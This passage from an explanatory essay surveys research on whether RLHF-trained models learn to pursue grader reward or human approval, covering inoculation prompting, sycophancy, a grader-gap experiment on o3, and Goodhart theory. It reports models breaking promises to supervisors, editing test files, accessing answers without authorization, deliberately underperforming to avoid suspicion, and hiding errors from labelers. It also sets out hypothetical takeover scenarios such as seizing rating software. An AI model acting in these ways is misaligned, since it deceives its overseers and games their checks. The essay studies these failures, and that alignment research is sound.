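| Not inoculated | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated, no instruction | almost never | 6% |
| Inoculated, training instruction restored | nearly 100% | 13% |

Other prompts also brought the behavior back, even one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on obviously false answers to trivia questions. Restoring the instruction produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, since the model learns from its own answers. A model inoculated against pleasing raters might behave well until a prompt mentions ratings, as one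 easily could in real use.

*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a variation in which the model first writes answers under an instruction not to misbehave. The model is then trained on those answers as if they were replies to a prompt that permits misbehavior. This made models less likely to become sycophantic or to tamper with the code that evaluated them, without changing the training signal.

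### Does a written aim help if a grader still decides?

Developers can also write down what they want. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A text like this can address cases that ratings never cover. For example, developers could write that a summary should be accurate even if no reader will check it. That sentence separates human values from human approval without anyone having to label a pair.

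But if a grader still judges the answers, the model gets evidence from two sources that may conflict. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested how much a written message affects what a model learns from later rewards. They generated about 56,000 documents saying that reward hacking (here, passing tests without solving the problem) is compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix flaws. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding problems whose incorrect tests rewarded cheating.

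The documents seemed to work at first. The model expressed the intended view when asked, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it became more broadly misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Misalignment scores averaged ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague. They ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs with the documents, and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them. When the researchers instead put the same message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. Inoculation may not always work this well, since Jose and Stastny cite another group that found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

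Jose and Stastny think documents can create a new association but can't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and being bad. In a further test, models trained on documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views adopted those views when they learned to cheat. The result is therefore less discouraging for a constitution, which mostly prescribes behavior a model already associates with being good. It is still a reason not to judge a written aim by whether the model agrees with it. Jose and Stastny also cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, which found that the effects of training on alignment-related text often didn't survive later training.

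The earlier toy model, in which one tendency follows human values and another follows ratings, suggests why. Suppose that written principles raise the starting odds in favor of human values from 99:1 to 9,999:1. If following the ratings still earns an extra point on 2% of prompts, the lead disappears after about 460 rounds instead of 230, so making the odds about a hundred times better only doubles the time. Cutting the conflict from 2% of prompts to 0.02% would make the original lead last a hundred times longer.

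Written principles should therefore help most when the grader applies them too. A grader instructed to check each claim against the source would stop rewarding some confident falsehoods, which would reduce the conflict. It would still reward the falsehoods it missed, and the model would learn from those mistakes regardless of the principles.

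## Do today's models pursue what their grader rewards?

Training on a grader's mistakes can give a model habits that score well. It may also give the model the aim of scoring well, which the model would then pursue in new ways whenever it expected to be graded. Researchers have documented the habits for years, but the evidence that models have this aim is newer and less settled.

### Flattery and convincing mistakes

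Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. All five showed it. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

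The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that labelers had compared for Anthropic. A language model described how the answers in each pair differed, and the researchers used these descriptions to predict the labelers' choices. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. Labelers also favored truthful answers, so the ratings rewarded both honesty and agreement, which conflict when a user is wrong. But reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, and only some kinds of sycophancy grew during it.

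In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long reading passages or computer programs it had written. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. Although nobody had asked it to mislead anyone, the trained model made up or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests people ran.

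Ratings from ordinary users can mislead training too. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more flattering. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but users who tried the update in early tests seemed to like it. A thumbs-up records approval of only one answer, and people can like each answer but dislike the model's overall behavior.

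### From known biases to new ones

Habits alone could explain all three cases, as Alex Turner's argument about reward implies. To find out whether a model is pursuing a more general aim, researchers have to test how it responds to a preference that training never rewarded it for satisfying.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained a Claude model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also began to exploit the other five, which it knew about only from the documents. Separate habits for the 47 wouldn't extend to the other five, so the model had learned a general tendency to do what it believed reward models score highly. Because the researchers deliberately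 trained it to behave this way, the experiment shows that a model can learn this general aim, but not that ordinary training teaches it.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in a model that nobody had designed to seek reward. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The two behave alike while a grader is present.

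When the grader rewards what developers want, good behavior can't show whether a model is seeking reward or cares about the developers' wishes. Adding cases where the two aims conflict may not help, though the same remedy works for birds and backgrounds. Suppose developers correct the label on a pair of rent summaries to favor the true one. A reward-seeker learns that the grader now rewards accuracy on such pairs and again gets full reward.

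Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treated a new preference as an established fact. The documents described only what the grader liked, never an AI acting on it, so that the models couldn't just copy the behavior. Stating the preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may not believe it or may realize it is being tested. One model, for example, sided with users because it reasoned that the real graders would reward doing so.

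Teaching a model a single new belief isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please its grader, however. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may have inferred that users like the style too. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style to please them.

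To prevent this, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader prefers feature f and some other party prefers its opposite, ¬f. In the other, they swap preferences. The measure is

grader gap = rate of f (grader prefers f, other party prefers ¬f) − rate of f (grader prefers ¬f, other party prefers f)

Suppose f is a list comprehension, which builds a list in one line of Python, and ¬f is a longer loop that does the same job. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the other party would have a negative gap.

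The other parties were people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an imaginary European law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested single versus double quotation marks and two ways of handling errors. These choices have no right answer, so there was little reason for the model to favor either side on its own.

### The rise during o3's training

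Højmark and colleagues mainly studied o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They took four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two opposite stories. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

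On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever party opposed it. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, their preference for one over the other changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had simply become more obedient to whatever they read. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither adequately explained the rise.

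The increase was strong on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise. It was smaller on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma, where it was uncertain or slightly negative for some pairs of parties. The researchers don't know why. Models may have sought reward less on those tasks, or they may have recalled the documents less often.

### A promise to a supervisor

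Quotation marks matter little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test using honesty instead. In one story, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two swap preferences. The model then has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can't finish its coding task without it.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
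|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers usually compare odds instead of percentages, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change. The model's belief that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the 87% figure doesn't show that they taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior, but learning that the leadership demands honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task had almost no effect. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made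 the promise and used the tool anyway.

The documents may also have prompted honesty just by mentioning it, regardless of who they described as wanting it. That could explain why both versions of the early checkpoint broke the promise much less often than before fine-tuning. It can't easily explain the 78-point difference between the two late copies, since both were fine-tuned on documents about honesty. The same pattern appeared on a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

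If a developer had trained the late checkpoint with a grader that rewarded honesty, they might have seen only the 9% and concluded that the model was fairly honest. The experiment suggests that much of this honesty would have depended on what the model predicted the grader would reward.

### Checks on models with known aims

Nobody knew beforehand what o3 was aiming at, so Højmark and colleagues also tried their method on models whose aims they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party each time. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points.

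On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers suggest that this version's training was the least successful of the three, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before they modified it. Both explanations are plausible, and the method did detect that this version had moved toward users. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for deciding which party a single model favors.

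A better check came from outside the project. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had used reinforcement learning to train two models on coding problems, rewarding any program that passed the tests. Both models learned to cheat by editing the test files.

| Model | Average grader gap before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

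These gaps are for comprehensions on short Python problems. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the increase suggests that the models learned something broader than one trick. Redwood separately reported that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about reward more openly than Kimi K2.5, which matches the difference in the table. However, the researchers' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that a model can learn to skip difficult tests without thinking about reward.

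The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short compared with the long projects that AI agents now take on. The fine-tuned copies may also differ from the original model in more than their beliefs about the grader. If the documents about the grader were more persuasive than the others, that would exaggerate every grader gap. But it wouldn't explain why the gap grew from one checkpoint to the next, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents.

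### A program as the grader

The grader in these experiments was an automated process that scores code, whereas the original objection to human feedback was about a person who compares answers. Bronson Schoen, a coauthor, wrote in a forum comment that the grader that models reason about can't be identified with an actual human. It doesn't seem to be some other human authority either. On coding tasks, models search for a literal grading program.

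The o3 result therefore supports the general form of the objection, that training can select for high ratings over what the ratings were meant to measure. It is weaker evidence on whether chatbots trained on human comparisons aim at human approval. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to a model and a kind of task. In their example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary conversation.

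In a forum post, *Puria's Shortform*, Puria (2026) suggests that models may treat automated graders and people differently. Models tend to follow automated graders to the letter, but they may do so less when people judge their work, and pay somewhat more attention to what the person intended. Puria worries that removing information about graders from the training data could blur this distinction. Literal compliance would still earn reward, and the model might then apply it to people as well. Puria considers this scenario possible but not the most likely.

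### Graders on models' minds

Højmark and colleagues collected further examples from 2026, drawn from outside evaluations and from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a hypothetical grader would check and adapted its answers accordingly. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organization that evaluates advanced models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a secret set of tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

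Models may also represent the grader without mentioning it. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Simple probes showed that Claude Fable 5 distinguished between tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward.

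Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behavior, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives reasons not to infer too much from it. The awareness mostly looked like a passive belief that someone would grade the work. Suppressing it mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned behavior, though one might expect such an increase if the model had been behaving well only for the grader's sake. The representations of this awareness were also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training tasks. These findings suggest that Fable 5's honesty depends less on the grader than the late o3 checkpoint's did, although suppression may have left part of the awareness in place.

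### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Developers train models on many kinds of tasks, partly in the hope that the models will learn what the tasks have in common. One common feature is a grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors, introduces a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

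To see why, suppose a model writes 10,000 answers during training. A habit that works in only one environment appears in 1% of the answers there, while reward-seeking appears in 0.1% of answers in every environment. Both earn reward whenever they appear.

| Number of environments | Times training reinforces each local habit | Times training reinforces reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
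| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 |

With one environment, the local habit gets ten times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking, but with 100, each local habit gets only a tenth as much. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, it would need ten times as many environments to catch up. An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, found a similar relationship in a more detailed toy model, where reward-seeking could start out less likely and still become dominant if training was varied enough.

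The argument works only if what a model learns about the grader in one environment carries over to others. Readers discussing *Physics of RL* also pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning generalize well, though neither is a form of reward-seeking. Varied training should reinforce those skills too, along with a general habit of doing what the user asked. Which of these is reinforced most depends on how often each earns reward, and reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where the grader makes mistakes or where reward-seeking is quicker to learn.

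A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. If every answer keeps its traits from one round to the next, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's weight, and w̄ is the average factor. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain more weight than answers without it. Suppose 20% of a model's answers mention a grader, and training multiplies the weight of those answers by 1.1 on average without changing the weight of the others. The average factor is then 1.02, and the share of answers that mention a grader rises to 0.22 / 1.02, or about 21.6%.

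The calculation doesn't depend on why those answers did better. Perhaps they came from longer reasoning, which solves more problems and also gives the model more chances to mention graders. In a small simulation, the researchers rewarded only the quality of actions, but a trait they had linked to quality also became more common. It became rarer when they linked it to poor quality, and it couldn't spread if no action showed it. So the increase in talk about graders during training doesn't prove that such talk earns reward. The contrastive experiment avoids part of this problem, because it tests whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does. But even a real tendency to follow the grader could have spread partly because it occurred alongside other traits that earned reward.

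### Failed replications and incoherent motives

At least one attempt to find the same rise in another model has failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the contrastive method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which programs check the answers. Reinforcement learning may produce reward-seeking only under some conditions, perhaps those of a larger or more varied run than Olmo's. Alternatively, training on the documents may not have worked. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively to get reliable results, and they warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

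Olmo does seem to become more aware of being tested as it trains. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the model's output mentions that it may be under evaluation. Of two otherwise identical versions, the one with about three more weeks of RLVR did this roughly twice as often. Together with vigji's result, this suggests that a model can become more aware of being tested without becoming more likely to side with its grader, although the two projects measured different things.

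Redwood Research doubts that today's models have a single clear motive. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* observes that models routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing code that works only on the test cases or playing down problems in their work, but calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent". Its *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is only one of several aims that would lead a model to score about equally well. Because these aims produce similar behavior in training, a large grader gap narrows down a model's aim without fully identifying it. The essay considers it far from certain that models will develop any of these aims, partly because inoculation prompting might let a model with good aims score almost as well.

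The evidence fits a mixture of habit and pursuit of reward better than it fits either alone. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, which fixed habits can't explain. Yet it still broke its promise 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The rise also varied across tasks, as one would expect of a tendency that applies only in some situations.

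### What later safety training changes

OpenAI hadn't yet given the o3 checkpoints the safety training that the released model received. That training might teach a model to put its developers' or users' wishes first. Evidence from released models is mixed. On the comprehension test, unmodified gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had trained for safety, still favored the grader by an average of 33 points, while Moonshot AI's unmodified Kimi K2.5 favored it by only 2. But neither figure shows what safety training did to either model, because the models differ in many other ways and the invented documents were all about OpenAI, which is less relevant to Kimi.

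Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training could teach a reward-seeker what graders want in particular situations without changing its aim. The model would then pass more tests but might not behave well on work that nobody can check. As preliminary support, they cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, in which training against deceptive behavior generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

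The order of training stages may matter as well. In Olmo 3, remarks about being evaluated were rare (about 1%) during pretraining and became much more common when the model learned to imitate sample answers. They almost disappeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. RLVR then brought them back. If reward-seeking changes the same way, a developer who reduces it at one stage would have to measure it again after every later stage.

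## How bad would it be if a model aimed at human approval?

A model that aims at human approval sounds fairly harmless, since people mostly approve of things that are good for them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre accepted that training would produce an AI that aims at good ratings, but asked, "Is that so bad?" He expected such an AI to go wrong wherever labelers make mistakes, and people to lose something in those cases, but he didn't see why that would be deadly.

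Wentworth's answer depends on how strongly the AI optimizes for approval. He thinks the modern economy already optimizes mildly for people's ratings, because businesses compete to sell what people expect to enjoy and remember enjoying. He thinks this leaves most people visibly well off but often not very happy from moment to moment. More of the same would be disappointing, but people would survive it. The cases he considers deadly involve a capable AI that has finished training and can act freely in the world.

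### Staged scenes and full databases

What such an AI would do depends on what its concept of "the rating process" refers to. Wentworth gave three possibilities:

| What counts as a good rating for the AI | What the AI does once it is powerful |
|---|---|
| A person would approve of snapshots taken at certain places and times | Makes those scenes look perfect and uses the rest of the universe for that purpose |
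| The labelers in a certain building press thumbs-up | Locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the button |
| The rating software records a thumbs-up | Takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up |

He called the database case the luckier one, but added that the AI might then cover the universe with databases. During training, an AI with any of these concepts would do ordinary good work, because it couldn't yet stage the scenes or overpower anyone.

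This is why Wentworth says the danger comes from how a concept generalizes rather than from small inaccuracies. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 100 and are always within 3 points of an option's true value. An AI that picks the highest-rated option will then get one at most 6 points worse than the best, however many options it searches. Now suppose the ratings are exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, but a staged scene worth nothing is rated 100. An AI searching for the highest rating will find the staged scene.

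Wentworth requires a rating to be roughly right everywhere, except for options that both the rating and the true values put near the bottom. Tyre objected that plenty of proxies fail in familiar settings. When he was 20, he tried to read more pages per day and drifted toward lighter books. His example fits Wentworth's point fairly well, because page counts badly overrate light books, and the requirement covers familiar options as well as new ones.

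Tyre's other doubt, which is harder to dismiss, is that training on feedback rewards a mixture of looking good and being good, so an AI might keep some real concern for people, which would weigh against seizing the labelers. Wentworth's cases assume an AI that plans toward a single concept and can overpower people. One reader of the dialogue found Alex Turner's more optimistic arguments convincing for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for systems that can find and absorb a lot of new information by themselves. Wentworth's cases therefore show what could happen if an AI pursued ratings strongly and single-mindedly, but they include no estimate of how likely an AI is to do so.

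### Labelers who see only part of the work

An AI can also do harm by pleasing labelers, even if it doesn't plan to overpower anyone. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied what RLHF rewards when a labeler sees only part of what the AI did. In their setup, the labeler forms a belief about what happened and rates the AI according to that belief.

Let G(s) be the true value of a series of events s, and G_obs(s) the value that the labeler expects after seeing the record. The labeler's errors are

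overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy might lead to, then compare the policy that looks best to labelers with the policy that is truly best. They define two ways to go wrong:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the labeler overestimates more than under the truly best policy, and the AI looks better as a result.
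- **Overjustification:** the labeler underestimates less, but the AI achieves less of what the labeler wants.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. He used the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. If the child instead carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it, that is overjustification. The parents learn that the child really is cleaning, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking in front of the television.

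In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI installs software while a human labeler reads the log. The AI can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that hides error messages. Suppose each attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −4, because nobody knows to fix it. Skipping is worth 0. An empty log could mean that the AI skipped the job or hid a failure. If the labeler thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid a failure, an empty log looks worth 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4 points.

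| What the AI does | True average value | Average value to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 2 | 2 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 2.8 |
| Skips the job | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF would teach this AI to hide errors. But if the labeler thought that more than half of empty logs meant a hidden failure, installing normally would look better to the labeler than hiding errors.

A labeler's suspicion can also make the AI behave worse. Suppose a different installer prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the AI requests a long log that leaves the reader 1 point worse off. A labeler who thinks no output usually means the AI skipped the job will reward the AI for requesting the log, a behavior called overjustification. If the labeler thinks no output usually means success, the AI gets its best ratings by skipping the job.

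Lang and colleagues proved that when the record depends only on what happened, and the policy that looks best isn't the best, at least one of these faults must appear. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that RLHF prefers looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its gap is larger, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

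The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. In the example, hiding errors loses 1 point on average, which is a nuisance. The same fault in an AI that runs a power station could be far worse. An AI can also develop this fault without understanding people, since trial and error is enough to find whatever earns approval. Filan saw some good in overjustification, because a developer who is worried about an AI might gladly accept some loss to see more of what it does.

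Developers can do better than ordinary RLHF if they know what the labeler sees and believes. Lang and colleagues corrected for the labeler's beliefs in four small simulations, and in three of them this produced the policy that was actually best when ordinary RLHF did not. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden a failure, so the labeler's dislike of hidden errors couldn't be inferred from the ratings.

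### How much selection can a flawed rating stand?

Wentworth's staged scene is an extreme error that a search for high ratings will find. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, asked when this happens in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the rating U as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an option and X is the labeler's error, and they assume that the error is independent of the value. They then ask how good the remaining options are, on average, if someone keeps only those with a rating above a threshold t, and raises t without limit.

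The answer depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, they become rare very fast. In a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of stock market returns, huge values are uncommon but not absurdly so. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact conditions:

- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of the remaining options rises without limit.
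- If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is heavier than the tail of V by more than a factor of t, the average value of the remaining options falls back to the average of all options.

For example, suppose value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the middle column below, errors follow the same bell curve, and in the last column they follow a standard heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

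| Options kept | Average value, light-tailed error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Top 1 in a billion | 4.4 | 0.003 |

With light-tailed errors, the options with the highest ratings are partly lucky and partly good. With heavy-tailed errors, they are almost all lucky.

Heavy tails also weaken the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its starting point. A model could raise its average score by 10 points by giving an answer that scores ten million once in every million answers. If scores are heavy-tailed, such answers were never extremely rare in the starting model, so the model needs to change only slightly and the penalty stays small. But when Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, they found mostly light tails. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model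 were roughly bell-shaped.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. Even in the bad case, strong selection does no worse than choosing an option at random, which is much milder than Wentworth's mechanical suits. This is because an option's error is assumed to be independent of its value, so a high rating can't count against the option. One author explained in a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that they chose this case to show that selection can fail even without a conflict between goals, since others had already shown that pursuing one goal can damage another.

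A reviewer of the 2023 post found independence implausible. Smiles normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with more artificial smiling faces than real ones. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but not one that an AI has filled with superhuman psychological manipulation. In these cases, the AI's actions make the error large, and the error doesn't behave like random noise. Thomas and Kwa agree that independence fails in practice. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to judge.

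The reassuring result can also fail when the labeler's errors depend on how good the options are. Kwa and colleagues describe labelers who judge very good and very bad options perfectly but make large, unbiased errors about mediocre ones. Almost all the top ratings then go to mediocre options that the labelers happened to overrate. Selecting more strictly for high ratings stops improving the result, even though the errors are light-tailed. In other cases, relying on an unbiased labeler can lead to choices that are worse than random. They think some dependence of this kind explains why other researchers have seen quality fall when they optimized hard against a reward model.

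The theorem is therefore a good guide when labelers make honest mistakes about options that nobody designed to fool them, as is partly the case with ordinary chatbots. The theorem gives little reason for reassurance about an AI that can create the conditions for its own high ratings, which is Wentworth's concern.

### Judging each act beforehand

Some researchers have proposed approval as a deliberate aim. In 2014, Paul Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents described an AI called Arthur that works for a person called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This differs from seeking approval in the usual sense:

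approval-directed: choose the action a with the highest expected value of [Hugh's rating of a, judged beforehand]

approval-seeking: choose the action a with the highest expected value of [the ratings Hugh will give after a]

Arthur wouldn't lock Hugh into a mechanical suit to get excellent ratings afterwards, because Hugh would rate that plan very poorly if asked beforehand. Arthur has no reason to change Hugh's mind or take over the rating software, because later ratings don't affect Arthur's choice. Hugh would also disapprove of Arthur resisting correction, so Arthur would let him fix mistakes.

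However, Arthur inherits Hugh's ignorance. Hugh might approve of an action because he doesn't see what is wrong with it, just as the SmartVault's owner would approve of a plan that hides a theft behind a screen. Christiano hoped that Hugh could judge better with the help of other approval-directed AIs. Arthur would also be hard to train, because a model that has learned from ratings might care about the ratings it will receive.

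Redwood Research discusses a training method with a similar structure, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The overseer rates each action partly on how useful it seems for the future, and training doesn't credit the action with rewards that come later. This removes the reward for starting a long scheme to fool the overseer, although Redwood notes that it doesn't guarantee the model will have any particular motive.

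### Deferring to wiser people

Christiano and colleagues sketched a more ambitious plan in 2021. A person would compare possible versions of themselves one day from now and choose which to trust with the next decision. They would probably choose a version who has eaten properly over one who has missed a meal because of something the AI did. That future self would choose a successor in the same way, and so on through a long chain. The last person in the chain would judge what the AI should do now, so nobody today would have to judge whether the distant future is good.

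The AI wouldn't need to predict those distant opinions in detail. It would mainly have to keep people safe and gather resources they could use once they had worked out what they wanted. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors could accumulate along the chain, but people already face this risk when they make choices that shape who they will become.

The plan includes two defenses against manufactured approval. First, the people who evaluate a possible future don't live in it, so the AI gains nothing by making that future's inhabitants easy to please. Second, with the paperclip advertisement, the AI should notice that almost any other advertisement would have left the same person opposed to a world full of paperclips. The person would have had no preference between the advertisements beforehand, so their unusual approval of that world deserves little trust.

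Averaging can also give the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a case in which most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad. Sanity would then be the unusual result, and the AI would need another reason to prefer it, such as the fact that people evolved to breathe ordinary air. The plan also relies on an honest account of what would happen in each possible future, and getting that account is the problem that eliciting latent knowledge is meant to solve.

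Some philosophers have defined value in terms of approval. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that calling an act right roughly means that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, that is, when we imagine as fully as possible what it would be like. By valuing something, he meant wanting to want it.

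If either of them is right, an AI that aimed at this kind of approval would be aiming at human values. Tyre and Wentworth disagree about the approval of actual people, who are often busy and poorly informed. A reader of their dialogue gave the example that most people, if asked how much they would spend to save one child from leukemia, would say no cost is too high. An ideal observer would also think of the other children the same money could save.

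Lewis allowed that different people might value different things even under ideal conditions. If so, developers who aimed an AI at idealized approval would still have to decide whose approval counts. And since no labeler is an ideal observer, the AI would have to infer what one would say from ordinary people's ratings.

### Which reward-seekers could people live with?

The tests of OpenAI's o3 suggest that real models may pursue reward itself more than anyone's considered approval. Redwood Research argued in May 2026 that such models are in many ways safer than a schemer, an AI that hides a long-term plan for power. A reward-seeker's goal often takes few resources to satisfy. Such a model usually seeks reward only on its current task, so it would report another copy of itself for a reward. It is also likely to misbehave visibly at first, because it can't wait for a better opportunity.

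How manageable a model is depends on what exactly it wants:

| What the model wants | What makes it easier to manage | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
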